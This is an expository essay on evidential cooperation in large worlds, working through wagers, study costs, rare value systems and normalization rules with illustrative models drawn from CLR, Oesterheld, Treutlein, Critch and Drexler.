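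A person's position can give her a comparative advantage. CLR describes someone with the influence to advise many other people. She could discourage them from working on anything her own values treat as unimportant, or she could give whatever advice is best for the value systems of all cooperators. The second option might benefit other value systems far more than anything most people who hold those values could do themselves.

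Trades based on comparative advantage are also riskier. An agent's comparative advantage may lie in work that is useless or even harmful by her own values, so if she has misjudged the others and they do not reciprocate, she gains nothing. By contrast, a lone contributor to the shared project in the earlier example would still have 0.6. CLR tentatively concludes that agents are less likely to make mistakes when they pursue convergent priorities, although it thinks comparative advantages can bring particularly large gains.

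CLR therefore recommends that agents include value systems that promise large gains, though they need not consider every plausible one. If agents do this, they have reason to expect that similar reasoners elsewhere are also looking for the most valuable trades.

### Does a wider scope raise the stakes?

Someone who doubts that ECL works might still act on it if she stands to gain much more when it works than she loses when it doesn't. Philosophers call this kind of argument a wager. *The evidentialist's wager* applies it to an altruist who is unsure whether to follow evidential or causal decision theory. Correlations between her decisions and those of other agents raise the stakes under the evidential theory but leave them unchanged under the causal theory. With enough correlated agents, she should act as the evidential theory recommends.

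CLR rejects a similar wager for ECL, on which we should act as if ECL works because our decisions would then bear on what happens across a vast number of civilisations, whereas otherwise they matter only here. CLR's reason is that agents who make use of the wider scope must also serve more value systems. This is clearest in the equal-share model with linear returns. In a compromise with a hundred members, an agent's decision is evidence about the holders of a hundred value systems instead of one, but her payoff is still 1.

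However, the payoff does rise when returns diminish, so CLR's reply does not rule out every wager. Treutlein's *Three wagers for multiverse-wide superrationality* (2018) defends three arguments of this kind that ECL should affect what we do. He later described it as containing a simple model with separate variables for correlations, gains from trade and the number of cooperators.

Whether large numbers help depends on what the agent is unsure about. Suppose two value systems have 1,000 holders each, and each holder has one unit of resources in her own region. In each region, a value system's return is the square root of the resources spent on it. If all 2,000 agents split their resources equally between the two systems, each system gets about 1,414, instead of the 1,000 it would get if agents served only their own values.

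An agent might doubt whether her decision is evidence about anyone else's. If it isn't, splitting her effort loses her values only about 0.29, in her own region. If it is evidence about all the others' decisions, her values gain 414. A 0.1% probability that everyone's decisions match is therefore enough to justify cooperating, and with more agents an even lower probability would be enough.

Alternatively, she might be confident that her decision matches those of the 1,000 agents who share her values, and doubt only whether the match extends to the other 1,000. If it doesn't, all the agents who share her values give up half their effort and get nothing back, so her values lose 293. If it does, her values still gain 414. She now needs a probability of at least 41% that the match extends to everyone. Multiplying the number of agents by a million would multiply the possible gain and loss by a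 million too, so she would need the same 41%.

More value systems would sometimes lower this threshold. With square-root returns and a hundred value systems, it is only about 9%. With levelling returns, it is 50% whether there are two value systems or a hundred. These figures assume that she must choose between equal shares and no help, but she could also give a little help and lose less if she is wrong.

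The same cancellation appears in Treutlein's more general model, which assumes additive separability and does not distinguish between agents with the same values and circumstances. If there are many agents, what an agent does for herself in her own region is negligible. A compromise then benefits her if the expected help from agents of other types outweighs what agents of her own type give up. Each side depends on how common she thinks the relevant agents are, and the total number of agents cancels out.

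In a reply to CLR, included as an endnote to CLR's text, Oesterheld says he thinks there is a good wager for any view on which an agent's decisions correlate with those of more agents who share her values. He compares a narrow and a broad view of these correlations. On the narrow view, her decisions correlate with those of 10 agents who share her values and none who don't. On the broad view, they correlate with those of 1 million agents who share her values and 200,000 who don't.

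If each agent who shares her values can do an equal amount for them, her decision matters 100,000 times as much on the broad view as on the narrow one. Even if she gives the broad view a probability of only 0.1%, it contributes an expected 1,000 like-minded agents, while the narrow view contributes about 10. She should therefore act mostly as if the broad view were true. On that view she also correlates with 200,000 agents with other values, who are potential trading partners.

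This answers someone who ignores ECL because she thinks her decisions probably correlate only with a handful of near-copies. It does not show that she should include more value systems, because nearly all the stakes come from the million agents who already share her values, and dilution does not affect what they do for those values. Whether she should trade with the other 200,000 is a separate question. By Treutlein's comparison, the trade benefits her values only if each of them provides more than five times as much for those values as each like-minded agent gives up, because there are five times as many like-minded agents.

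Oesterheld says only that broader views may also happen to include more agents with other values. The wager favours whichever view has the most like-minded agents. A third view, with 2 million agents who share her values and none who don't, would have twice the stakes of the broad view, but she would have nobody to trade with.

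## The cost of understanding many value systems

In the equal-share model, agents already know what every member of the compromise wants. Real agents must learn what the holders of each value system care about, work out which projects would serve those goals, and judge whether they are well placed to carry out those projects. They must repeat much of this work for each value system they add.

### Why limited agents use simple rules

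Oesterheld thinks that agents could cooperate quite well without solving the compromise problem formally. Most people have never studied game theory, but their intuitions about fairness are good enough for most negotiations. A formal solution would not be enough either, because nobody can write down the utility functions of distant cooperators, or even describe their own goals that precisely.

Oesterheld therefore lists some informal rules, which are examples of what CLR calls cooperation heuristics. One is that if cooperators are evenly split on an issue, none of them should work on it, because their efforts would cancel out. The philosopher Toby Ord has similarly suggested that charities campaigning for and against gun control could each donate some of their funds to a cause that both support. Another of Oesterheld's rules is that an agent should check for bias by asking whether superrational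 agents with other values would plausibly make the same decision.

A rule like this will sometimes lead to the wrong action. It can still be the best rule for an agent with limited time if its average benefit, minus the effort of using it, is higher than any other rule's.

Thinking in terms of rules also helps explain how agents' decisions could be correlated. Agents across the universe differ in their resources, their knowledge and how common their values are, so few of them face the same practical choices. But CLR suggests that their situations are more alike at a general level, because each has to choose a way of selecting heuristics and has reason to choose the one that would produce the largest gains if everyone used it. Two agents who use the same method may still act very differently if only one of them is well placed to help a particular value system.

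### Adding study costs to the model

The equal-share model can include the resources that agents spend on study. As before, the numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that agents must study every value system in the compromise, including their own, and that each takes a fraction *c* of an agent's resources. In a compromise with *m* members, the holders of each value system spend *cm* on study and divide the remaining 1 − *cm* equally among the members. With square-root returns, each of the *m* regions contributes √((1 − *cm*)/*m*) to a member's goals, so her payoff is √(*m*(1 − *cm*)).

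This payoff is highest when *m* = 1/(2*c*), which means everyone spends half their resources on study. The table shows the payoffs when *c* is 0.05, along with the results for two of the other kinds of returns.

| Members (*m*) | Square-root returns, no study cost | Square-root returns | Levelling returns | Linear returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.34 | 1.24 | 0.90 |
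| 4 | 2 | 1.79 | 1.33 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 2.24 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 3.87 | 1.94 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 4.47 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With square-root returns, the best compromise has ten members. Each additional member leaves the others worse off, and with twenty members the agents use all their resources on study and help nobody. With levelling returns, the best number is four, and in a compromise of ten each member does slightly worse than she would alone. With linear returns, spreading effort more widely gains nothing, so every new member leaves the others worse off.

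The 5% figure is arbitrary, and in the model every value system takes the same effort to study. In practice, someone who understands one version of utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize total well-being, will need little time to understand another. A compromise could therefore include many similar value systems with only the effort needed to study a few.

### How much an agent needs to know

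The amount of study needed also depends on how precise the knowledge has to be. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that human values are fragile, meaning that leaving out one small part of them can ruin the result. In his example, an agent who knew everything about human values except that people get bored by repetition might fill the future with a single excellent experience, replayed forever. If distant agents' values are equally fragile, helping them would require extremely detailed knowledge.

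Oesterheld agrees that human values are fragile, but less so than Yudkowsky suggests. A future of repetitive happiness may be dull, but he considers it much better than one full of suffering, though he admits that his own values may influence this judgement. Yudkowsky was also thinking about how to give an AI the values of one particular species. A superrational cooperator has an easier task because she only needs to benefit many cooperators, no matter which ones.

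How precisely someone needs to understand other value systems depends on how values are distributed. If the value systems of evolved agents form small, widely separated clusters, someone who slightly misjudges one will serve goals that nobody has. If they fill one continuous region, the same mistake just benefits agents whose values differ slightly from the ones she had in mind. Oesterheld gives a reason to expect few gaps. Religions and political movements on Earth combine ideas partly by historical accident, and history will have gone differently elsewhere. On some planet, a book much like the Bible may include an instruction to fast during Ramadan. If he is right, a rough understanding of many value systems may be worth more than an exact understanding of a few.

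### Believing in one rule and following another

An agent who saves effort by using a simple rule can also deceive herself about which rule she is using. CLR uses the term "superrationalizing" for cases where a person thinks she follows one cooperation heuristic but actually follows another. If she is wrong about her own rule, she will also be wrong about what similar reasoners elsewhere are doing.

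CLR illustrates this with two invented groups, the Straightforwardists and the Complicatedists. Most value systems in the compromise share the Straightforwardists' priorities, while the Complicatedists have unusual ones and see little value in the projects most others favour.

The Straightforwardists notice that they would do very well if everyone thought crudely about the compromise and simply picked projects that help many value systems. They therefore decide that crude thinking is good enough and expect others to decide the same. But they were drawn to crude thinking because it favours them, a reason the Complicatedists don't share.

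The Complicatedists make the opposite mistake. They worry that others will overlook them, so they take special care of neglected value systems. They put disproportionate effort into helping Supercomplicatedism, which has very few adherents and priorities that are very hard to take into account, and hope that others are taking the same care of Complicatedism. However, they are cautious because their own values risk being overlooked, and agents with popular values do not share this caution.

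Complicatedists can also go wrong by being too trusting. Suppose most members favour a project, Z, that does nothing for Complicatedism. The Complicatedists might work on Z anyway, reasoning that if they do their part conscientiously, whoever is best placed to help them will do theirs. CLR considers this sound in theory but risky.

Some made-up numbers show the risk. Suppose the Complicatedists have one of ten regions and can produce 1 for themselves by working on their own goals. Someone in another region has an unusual opportunity to produce 3 for Complicatedism, but she will find it only if she looks. If the Complicatedists switch to Z, they get 3 if she finds and takes the opportunity, and 0 if she works on Z like everyone else. Complicatedism has the same weight in the compromise utility function in both cases. Switching makes the Complicatedists better off on average only if the probability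 that she finds and takes the opportunity is above one third.

CLR argues that the Complicatedists' own behaviour is evidence about this probability. If they take up Z without checking whether they could do a great deal for some obscure value system, they should not expect her to have checked either. She may even benefit from Z, in which case she has less reason to look for alternatives than they had. CLR concludes that agents should work on popular projects only when they have a comparative advantage in them, and that everyone should keep looking for special opportunities to help value systems with unusual priorities.

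For the same reason, CLR advises people to be careful about calling a project "good from an MSR perspective". People who hear this may do more of the project without asking whether they could do something better. If everyone settles for actions that are merely good by the compromise utility function, some value systems can predictably lose, even though agents who maximize the function properly would distribute the gains equally.

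Honest mistakes matter less. CLR hopes that if people sincerely look for the rule that is best for the whole compromise, their errors will favour a given value system about as often as they harm it. The equal-share model supports this to some extent. Suppose two value systems have square-root returns, and in each region the agents mistakenly give 80% of their effort to one of them, chosen at random. The average payoff falls only from 1.41 to 1.34, not counting the effort spent on study. But a value system that agents overlook in every region gets nothing.

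### Starting from the values we know

In practice, CLR proposes including only value systems that we can observe on Earth. Its *Commenting on MSR, Part 1* argues that we can say nothing specific about the most alien parts of the universe, so we may as well ignore them. Our world is probably representative of some others, just as a random television channel probably resembles some other channels. Many distant civilisations will have produced values that we would recognise.

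An agent hopes for cooperation from partners elsewhere, not from the people on Earth who hold these values. CLR thinks it highly debatable whether any two humans reason similarly enough for such cooperation, and the proposal does not depend on their doing so. Earth's value systems serve as a sample of those that exist elsewhere. They are also the ones we can help most effectively, because we can talk to the people who hold them, ask which projects they consider important and check their reasoning. CLR regards this direct acquaintance as a comparative advantage in itself.

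CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* sketches how people might go about this:

1. Give each value system a preliminary weight according to how many of its adherents are seriously interested in ECL and how influential they are.
2. Flatten these weights to correct for historical accident.
3. Find out which projects are most valuable to each value system, and adjust them so that they help the others more or harm them less.
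4. Look for projects that would be good for most value systems but are not on anyone's list.
5. Choose a project by comparative advantage among the people interested in ECL.

The second step is necessary because the few people who discuss ECL come from a small number of communities, whose founders could easily have held other views. CLR suggests using surveys of moral intuitions, perhaps including people who reject superrationality. Oesterheld has a similar concern that the first people to adopt superrationality may differ from later adopters as much as the typical computer user in 1970 differed from the typical user today.

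In the last step, people compare themselves only with others on Earth. CLR thinks this is much easier than a comparison with agents in unknown regions, and about as useful.

For unfamiliar value systems, CLR relies on the lottery that decides who studies what. The lottery creates new comparative advantages, since anyone who draws a rare value system becomes one of the few people who understand it. CLR also suggests spending an hour each month on a randomly chosen value system, because the first easy ideas for helping it are likely to be the most productive. But a lottery works only if people accept the result. Someone who would back out after rolling five sixes in a row has not really given the rarest value systems a chance of being studied, and she should expect similar reasoners to back out too.

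Gloor calls his post "highly speculative" and says he is working through the implications as an exercise, without being convinced that people should act on them. He doesn't find it obvious that the procedure would still produce gains after allowing for all the ways it could go wrong.

### Who loses when everyone helps familiar values

If we help only the value systems we know, agents in civilisations with completely different values will probably help only the ones they know, which may not include ours. CLR considers this reasonable and efficient. But the rule favours widely known value systems. CLR notes elsewhere in the same text that simple value systems such as utilitarianism are probably familiar to many agents, while parochial ones are familiar to few.

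In the model with study costs, a value system's gains could depend heavily on how many regions are familiar with it. Suppose agents in every region study the ten value systems most familiar to them, using 5% of their resources on each. That leaves half of their resources, or 0.05 units for each value system, which produces about 0.22 with square-root returns. A value system that is familiar in ten regions gets 2.24 in total, the same as in a compromise with ten members. One that is familiar in eighteen regions gets 4.02. One that is familiar in only two regions, including its own, gets 0.45, less than the 0.97 its holders could have had by working only for themselves.

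People with widely familiar values should therefore be suspicious of the rule's appeal to them. They may be making the Straightforwardists' mistake of recommending a way to save effort that happens to suit them. Oesterheld's warning about convenient exclusions also applies here.

One reply is that the rule does not mention any particular values. Agents who had no idea how familiar their own values were might well agree to it, since a value system of average familiarity gets 2.24. Another reply is that weight alone would do little for value systems that nobody understands. CLR's lottery protects value systems that are unfamiliar to most people, but only if they have some adherents on Earth.

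### Dividing the study or postponing it

In the model, every agent studies every value system, which is wasteful if there are many agents in each region. Suppose each agent instead spends 5% of her resources studying a single value system and the other 95% helping it. If the agents in each region are spread evenly over twenty value systems, each member's payoff is √(20 × 0.95), or about 4.36, compared with 0 when every agent studies all twenty.

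The model leaves out a drawback of specializing. An agent who understands only one value system cannot tell whether she would have been better at helping another, so she may miss her comparative advantage. CLR suggests that people interested in ECL should meet, rank one another by what they are good at, and agree on who does what. The group could then make comparisons that no member could make alone, although coordinating would take up some of the time saved by specializing.

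Alternatively, people could leave most of the study to their successors. Oesterheld points out that some activities would benefit cooperators whatever their values turn out to be, provided that future agents can discover those values. These include doing more research on ECL and persuading more people to cooperate superrationally. He also recommends making sure that advanced AI systems reason correctly about decision theory, so that they can work out the compromise. If such systems reduced the cost of study from 5% to 1%, the best number of members in the square-root model would rise from ten to fifty, and each member's payoff would rise from 2.24 to 5.

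Oesterheld thinks that letting an AI reason about ECL for itself is safer than building a particular compromise into it. If ECL turned out not to work, an AI designed to serve the values of distant agents would be much worse for us than one with our own values. An AI that reasoned about ECL for itself could correct our mistakes, and if it discovered that there were no other agents, it could stop spending resources on them. But Oesterheld argues that the AI's starting values would still affect the compromise, so people would have to choose those values carefully.

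An agent who investigates whether a compromise is good for her also risks discovering that it isn't, and similar reasoners may then abandon it when they are in the same position. Oesterheld therefore thinks that agents should commit to the compromise before looking into such questions.

### Rules that need little knowledge

Agents could avoid much of the work of studying other value systems by concentrating on what nearly everyone wants. Oesterheld calls values "universalist" if a large fraction of superrational agents share them. Suppose the members of a group all care about justice, welfare and freedom, and each also cares about her own community and traditions. Work on the shared concerns is a convergent priority, so moving resources to it from private concerns can make everyone better off without anyone having to learn about the others' traditions.

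Many private concerns would have little influence on the compromise anyway. Oesterheld observes that many people like Marxism, Islam or the United States but many others dislike them, so it is unclear whether the compromise utility function would favour any of them.

A broad rule can be worth following even if it serves each member poorly. Suppose the agents in each of ten regions work only on shared concerns, and each region's work is worth *g* to every member, on a scale where 1 is the value to a member of a region whose agents serve it alone and need no study. Each member then gets 10*g*, which is more than the 2.24 from the ten-member compromise with study costs if *g* is above about 0.22. The rule's weakness is that *g* may differ between members. For someone who cares only about her own traditions, *g* is 0, so she would be better off working alone. Oesterheld acknowledges that a shift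 towards shared concerns is bad for agents like her. He adds that others may care about shared concerns only after they have secured enough of something private, such as their own well-being.

Oesterheld applies the same reasoning to the kinds of morality that people should promote. Following the philosopher Joshua Greene, he argues that conservatives who value authority, loyalty and sanctity usually mean their own group's authorities and sacred things. Distant agents can't serve those values without knowing the group. They can more easily serve a concern for care or fairness, so he recommends spreading these. Surveys he cites show that the communities most open to superrationality are overwhelmingly liberal, so their members have reason to check this conclusion for superrationalizing. Some of his advice goes against his own sympathies, though. He describes himself as primarily a utilitarian,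 but suggests persuading utilitarians to care about things besides welfare.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch has more recently proposed a way to identify norms that requires even less knowledge. *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* starts from the kind of coordination problem that the economist Thomas Schelling made famous. For example, two people have agreed to meet in Paris but cannot communicate, so each tries to guess where the other will go, and both are likely to choose the Eiffel Tower. Critch imagines a similar game in which beings from all kinds of successful civilisations have to call some type of behaviour "good" or "bad", and all try to give the most common answer. The behaviour is "Schelling-good" or "Schelling-bad" depending on which answer would be most common.

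Critch defines stealing roughly as violating another agent's control over resources without permission, in a way that upsets stable expectations. Any complex civilisation or group of civilisations needs some stable expectations about who controls what. This is a simple argument that stealing is bad, and it is hard to think of an equally simple argument that it is good. Diverse reasoners would notice this difference and expect others to notice it, so they would converge on "bad". By similar reasoning, Critch concludes that mutually beneficial trade is good.

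In this game, a larger population can make the task easier. If ten more strangers try to meet in Paris, the Eiffel Tower becomes an even safer guess, because a large group's most common choice is easier to predict than one person's. An agent trying to help three hundred value systems has to learn about each of them, while an agent looking for a Schelling answer only has to find an argument simple enough for nearly everyone to recognise.

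The resulting norms therefore give limited guidance. Critch means them to count for or against an action, other things being equal, and he does not claim that beings who recognise a norm would follow it. He also admits that the method is harder to apply to questions that depend on one species' biology and history, such as sexuality and gender. Agents who agree that mutually beneficial trade is good still don't know what to offer one another, which is what they need to study in ECL.

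It is also uncertain whether the norms extend to agents who can never meet. Critch's argument relies on civilisations growing and surviving better if they don't steal from each other. One commenter on the essay doubted that this argument shows it is bad to steal from civilisations with which we have no causal connection. The commenter thought we might still hope that successful civilisations would apply the norms they had learned from dealing with their neighbours to such cases.

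## What a rare or uncertain value system adds

An agent who can study only some value systems has a reason to skip those that few others hold or that may not exist. The equal-share model does not show how much she would lose by skipping them, because it assumes that all value systems are equally common and that everyone knows this. Treutlein has a more general model, in which agents must rely on probabilities alone.

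### Weighting other agents by probability

Treutlein sorts agents into types. Agents of one type have the same values and the same opportunities, and the model assumes that they all act alike. Each of the *n* agents knows her own type but nobody else's. The expected utility of an agent of type *t* is

EU<sub>t</sub> = u<sub>t,t</sub> + (n − 1) × Σ<sub>s</sub> p(s | t) × u<sub>s,t</sub>

Here u<sub>s,t</sub> is what one agent of type *s* produces for the goals of type *t*, and p(s | t) is the probability, for an agent of type *t*, that any given other agent is of type *s*. Σ<sub>s</sub> adds up the products for all types, including *t* itself. The first term is what the agent produces for her own goals, and the rest is what she expects from the other *n* − 1 agents.

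The first term matters a great deal in a small group, but if *n* is large, it is negligible and expected utility is about (n − 1) × Σ<sub>s</sub> p(s | t) × u<sub>s,t</sub>. Suppose there are three agents and two equally likely types, and each agent can produce *x* for her own goals and *y* for the other type's goals as long as *x*² + *y*² = 1. Counting herself, each agent expects two agents to share her values and one not to. The best symmetrical compromise gives her an expected utility of 2.24, compared with 2 without a compromise, a gain of 12%. With very many agents, she expects the two sides to be almost equal in size, and the gain is 41%.

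With large *n*, the factor *n* − 1 cancels when we compare a compromise with no trade, so she gains if

Σ<sub>s≠t</sub> p(s | t) × (what each agent of type *s* adds for *t*) > p(t | t) × (what each agent of type *t* gives up)

Suppose an agent thinks 10% of agents belong to a second type and 90% to her own. If each agent of the second type would add 3 units for her goals, the average contribution across all agents is 0.3 units. She gains if the agents of her own type each give up less than a third of a unit.

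The formula multiplies probability by help, so a high value of one can offset a low value of the other. A type with a 1% probability whose members would each add 100 units is worth as much to her as a type with a 50% probability whose members would each add 2.

### When everyone agrees which type is rare

The effect of rarity depends on what the rare agents themselves believe. In one of Treutlein's examples, two types agree about how common each type is. Agents again choose any *x* and *y* with *x*² + *y*² = 1, which corresponds to square-root returns on one unit of resources. If the types are equally common, each gets 0.5 without trade and 0.71 with it, a gain of 41%.

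Now suppose three quarters of agents are of the common type and one quarter of the rare type. Without trade, the common type gets 0.75 and the rare type 0.25. Under the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the gains, every agent spends about 85% of her resources on the common type's goals and 15% on the rare type's. The common type then gets about 0.92 and the rare type about 0.39, which are gains of 23% and 55%.

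These results depend on how the solution weights each type. Treutlein follows the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten in weighting types by their frequency, so that splitting one type into two identical ones doesn't change the outcome. With equal weights, the common type would gain only 17% and the rare type 92%.

The first two rows of the table come from Treutlein's example, and the other two apply the same method to rarer types.

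| Share of agents who are of the rare type | Gain of the common type | Gain of the rare type |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 41% |
| 25% | 23% | 55% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 60% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 62% |

As the second type becomes rarer, the common type's gain shrinks towards the rare type's share of the population. There are few rare agents, but they spend nearly all their resources on the common type's goals, so the common type gains almost everything they can produce. The rare agents accept this because many common agents help each of them. With square-root returns, even a tiny contribution from each common agent adds up to more than the rare agents could produce for themselves.

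Agents with a common value system therefore lose little by leaving out one that 1% of agents hold, but the agents who hold it lose a great deal.

### When each type thinks the other is rare

Agents may also disagree about which values are common. Each agent knows that at least one region has produced someone with her values, but she may have no such evidence about other value systems. Treutlein finds it more plausible that agents overestimate how common their own values are than how common other values are.

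In his next example, two types are equally common, but an agent of either type gives probability *p* to another agent sharing her type and 1 − *p* to the agent being of the other type. If every agent produces *x* for her own goals and *y* for the other type's, each expects *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* from every other agent. Without trade she expects *p*. The best compromise yields √(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²), so her proportional gain is

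√(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²) / *p* − 1

The gain is 41% if *p* is 0.5, 5.4% if *p* is 0.75, and 0.6% if *p* is 0.9. Treutlein credits the observation to Stuart Armstrong, who called it a "double decrease" because a lower probability of the other type reduces the gain in two ways. Each agent expects fewer others to help her, so she gives less, and the agents of the other type do the same. At *p* = 0.5, each agent gives half her resources to the other type's goals, compared with 10% at 0.75 and 1.2% at 0.9. When the other type is already improbable, halving its probability cuts the gain to about a quarter.

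An agent of the common type in the earlier example also thought that a quarter of agents were of the other type, but she gained 23% rather than 5.4%. The gains differ because the other type has different beliefs about how common her type is. Agents who know that they are rare expect most of their help to come from the common type, so they work mainly on its goals. They have much less reason to do this if they think they are in the majority. To judge what a new value system would add, an agent therefore needs to know both how common its holders are and how common they think her own type is.

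Doubts about how other agents make decisions have the same effect. Treutlein extends the model to include agents whose choices are independent of the cooperators' choices, and finds that such doubts amount to giving the affected types less weight. If the doubts apply equally to every type, the relative weights stay the same. But suppose half of all agents share an agent's values, and she thinks 90% of them decide as she does but only 10% of the others do. The relevant weights are then 0.45 and 0.05, a ratio of nine to one. If agents of the other type have matching doubts, the gain is 0.6% of what the cooperators would otherwise have produced for her, just as when *p* is 0.9. In this model, DiGiovanni's worry that decisions correlate mainly among agents with shared values therefore reduces the gain as much as a belief that other value systems are rare.

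### Returns that diminish faster

The double decrease depends on how utility grows with resources. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) describes a case in which agents lose very little by being generous, namely competition on Earth if AI made production vastly more efficient. For illustration, he assumes that each party's utility is the logarithm of its resources, so every doubling adds the same utility.

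Suppose two parties each hold half a unit of resources. If the total grows by 50% and one party takes 90% of it, the other is left with 0.15 units, less than it started with. If the total grows a thousandfold and one party takes 90%, the other still has 100 units, two hundred times what it started with. The greedy party gains only about 9% more utility than it would have under an equal split. Drexler argues that this small bonus does not justify the risk of conflict, and he calls the range of outcomes in which everyone gains enormously "Paretotopia".

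Treutlein applies logarithmic returns to the two types that each think the other is rare. Each agent has *r* units of resources. The table compares the results with those for square-root returns.

| Probability *p* that another agent shares one's type | Gain, square-root returns | Gain, logarithmic returns, *r* = 100 | Gain, logarithmic returns, *r* = 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 70% | 93% |
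| 0.75 | 5.4% | 17% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 0.6% | 3.3% | 9.4% |

With logarithmic returns, the best compromise has each agent give a fraction 1 − *p* of her resources to the other type, so at *p* = 0.9 she gives 10% rather than 1.2%. If she has a billion units, giving away 10% reduces the utility she can produce for her own goals by only 0.5%, while the other type gets 89% of what all her resources would have given it. Agents who expect few helpers can therefore still expect each one to help a lot, so the gain falls roughly in proportion to the expected number of helpers.

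Treutlein writes that trade is possible in this example only if *p* ≤ 1/*r*. This must be a misprint, since it would rule out every gain in the last two columns. His formulas imply the condition (1 − *p*)*r* > 1, because an agent gives (1 − *p*)*r* units to the other type, and the logarithm is above zero only if this is more than one unit. Trade therefore requires the other type to have a probability above 1% when *r* = 100, and above one in a billion when *r* = 10⁹.

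How reassuring this is depends on what the agents want. A person's own well-being may rise with the logarithm of her wealth, but someone who wants as many happy lives as possible may value the billionth unit of resources as highly as the first. The second person's returns are then closer to linear, so she gains little or nothing from spreading effort across regions.

### How rare is too rare?

None of these calculations includes the effort of studying a value system. When fewer agents hold a value system, they can give less help, but their goals are no easier to understand. CLR lists how common a value system is and how widely known it is as separate ways in which cooperators differ. If the benefit of including a value system depends on how common it is and the effort of studying it does not, there must be some frequency below which including it is not worth the effort.

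Treutlein's model doesn't include the resources agents spend studying each other, so we infer this threshold by adding them. Suppose each agent must spend a fraction *c* of her resources studying the other type before she can trade with it. With square-root returns and agreed frequencies, let *q* be the rare type's share of agents. Without study or trade, the two types get 1 − *q* and *q*. After study, the squares of what they get can sum to at most 1 − *c*. Both can gain only if (1 − *q*)² + *q*² is less than 1 − *c*, which means 2*q*(1 − *q*) must be greater than *c*.

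The table gives this threshold and the thresholds for the two cases in which each type thinks the other is rare. In those two cases, the threshold applies to the probability that each type assigns to the other.

| Resources spent on study | Agreed frequencies, square-root returns | Each thinks the other is rare, square-root returns | Each thinks the other is rare, logarithmic returns, *r* = 10⁹ |
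|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% | 19% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 9% | 0.08% |

If study takes a fifth of the resources, the threshold falls to about a fifth when the types agree on their frequencies. When each type thinks the other is rare and returns are square-root, the threshold only halves, because of the double decrease.

Agents who are unsure whether a value system exists can treat that uncertainty as a lower probability. This is another reason, besides CLR's, to start with the values we know, since a value system with adherents on Earth has certainly arisen at least once.

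### Many rare value systems together

Ignoring every value system below the threshold could exclude a large part of the population. Suppose three quarters of agents share one value system, and the remaining quarter is spread evenly over a hundred others, each held by 0.25% of agents. If studying any one of these takes 5% of an agent's resources, all hundred fall below the 2.6% threshold, so a quarter of all agents would be excluded. If study took no resources, including all hundred would raise the common type's utility by 28% under the same bargaining rule, compared with 23% if the whole quarter shared a single value system. The gain is larger because, with diminishing returns, resources achieve more when spread in small amounts over many goals.

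No agent would have enough resources to study all hundred rare value systems, but with CLR's lottery each agent would study only one and divide her remaining resources between that one and the common one. Each rare value system would then get help from a hundredth of the agents. In the model, the hundred then count as a single value system held by a quarter of agents, which is far above the threshold. So the threshold is a reason against having everyone study a rare value system, but not against having a few agents study it.

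Agents could also save effort if the rare value systems are similar enough that many can be studied together. Treutlein leaves open whether values fall into a few clusters or there are as many types as agents. The second possibility would undermine the approximation for large *n*. If each type has only a handful of members however large the universe is, an agent's own region still affects the calculation. Her position is then closer to that of the three agents who gained 12% instead of 41%.

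A lottery also does nothing about the double decrease. If holders of each rare value system believe most agents elsewhere share their values, they will give little to the common type, no matter how many rare value systems there are.

Agents' beliefs about one another are also the weakest part of the model. Treutlein assumes a common prior: all agents start with the same probabilities for how types are distributed, and their beliefs differ only because each has learned her own type. If one type is three times as common as another under this prior, the rarer type must assign three times as high a probability to meeting the common type as the common type assigns to meeting the rarer one. An agent can therefore work out what probability a newcomer assigns to meeting her type.

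Treutlein considers a common prior unrealistic for ECL, at least among humans, and warns that dropping this assumption could reduce the gains further or invalidate the analysis. Without a common prior, an agent might correctly estimate that a value system is widespread and still gain nothing by including it, because its holders think her value system does not exist.

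## How the rule for sharing gains decides who pays for a new member

Existing members can't tell whether they would gain from including a new value system until they know how much weight it would get, even if many agents hold it, its goals are easy to understand, and its holders know that the existing members exist. Treutlein's proof that all members should maximize the same weighted sum does not determine the weights.

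### Why equal weights are not neutral

Even if every value system gets the same weight, its influence on the result depends on the units in which it measures utility, so choosing a unit amounts to choosing a weight. For example, Oesterheld's second cake player values a strawberry cake at 4 and a vanilla cake at 1. Values of 400 and 100 would describe the same preferences, but they would count a hundred times as much in an unweighted sum.

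A common remedy is range normalization, which sets each value system's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1. Oesterheld rejects it because it can leave some members worse off than with no compromise. In his example, a millionaire and a beggar have different goals. If the two goals count equally, the millionaire devotes half her resources to the beggar's goals and gets very little back.

Suppose the millionaire's region has 100 units of resources, the beggar's has 1, and spending x units on a person's goals in either region gives that person √x units of value. Each would get 10 + 1 = 11 if both regions served only his or her goals, and 0 if neither region served them at all, so range normalization gives the two equal weights.

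| Rule | Millionaire | Beggar |
|---|---|---|
| No compromise | 10 | 1 |
| Equal weights | 7.78 | 7.78 |
| Weights in proportion to resources | 11.00 | 0.11 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 10.58 | 3.02 |

The third rule resembles CLR's preliminary weights, which depend on the number and influence of a value system's holders. With square-root returns, the best split gives each value system effort in proportion to the square of its weight. A weight ratio of 100 to 1 therefore leaves the beggar with about a ten-thousandth of the effort, so he would do better alone. A ratio of 10 to 1 would give both a gain of about 9%. In an idealized version of its procedure, CLR then adjusts these weights until all value systems benefit about equally.

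The Nash bargaining solution needs no separate adjustment for power, because it always gives the millionaire at least the 10 she can get without a deal.

### How variance normalization works

Range normalization can also fail when everyone has equal resources. Oesterheld imagines one agent who cares almost entirely about one very rarely attainable state of the world, and another who divides all states into good and bad. Most decisions affect the chance of a good state, while hardly any affect the chance of the rare one. If both utility functions are scaled to run from 0 to 1, nearly everyone will nearly always act to benefit the second agent.

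Variance normalization instead scales each utility function by how much it typically varies. Suppose achieving either agent's goal is worth 1 on that agent's own scale, and failing is worth 0:

1. List the possible outcomes and give each a probability. Here there are 100 equally likely outcomes. The first agent achieves her rare goal in one of them, and the second achieves his common goal in fifty.
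2. Find each agent's average utility, which is 0.01 for the rare goal and 0.5 for the common one.
3. Find the variance, which is the average squared distance from that average. It is 0.0099 for the rare goal and 0.25 for the common one.
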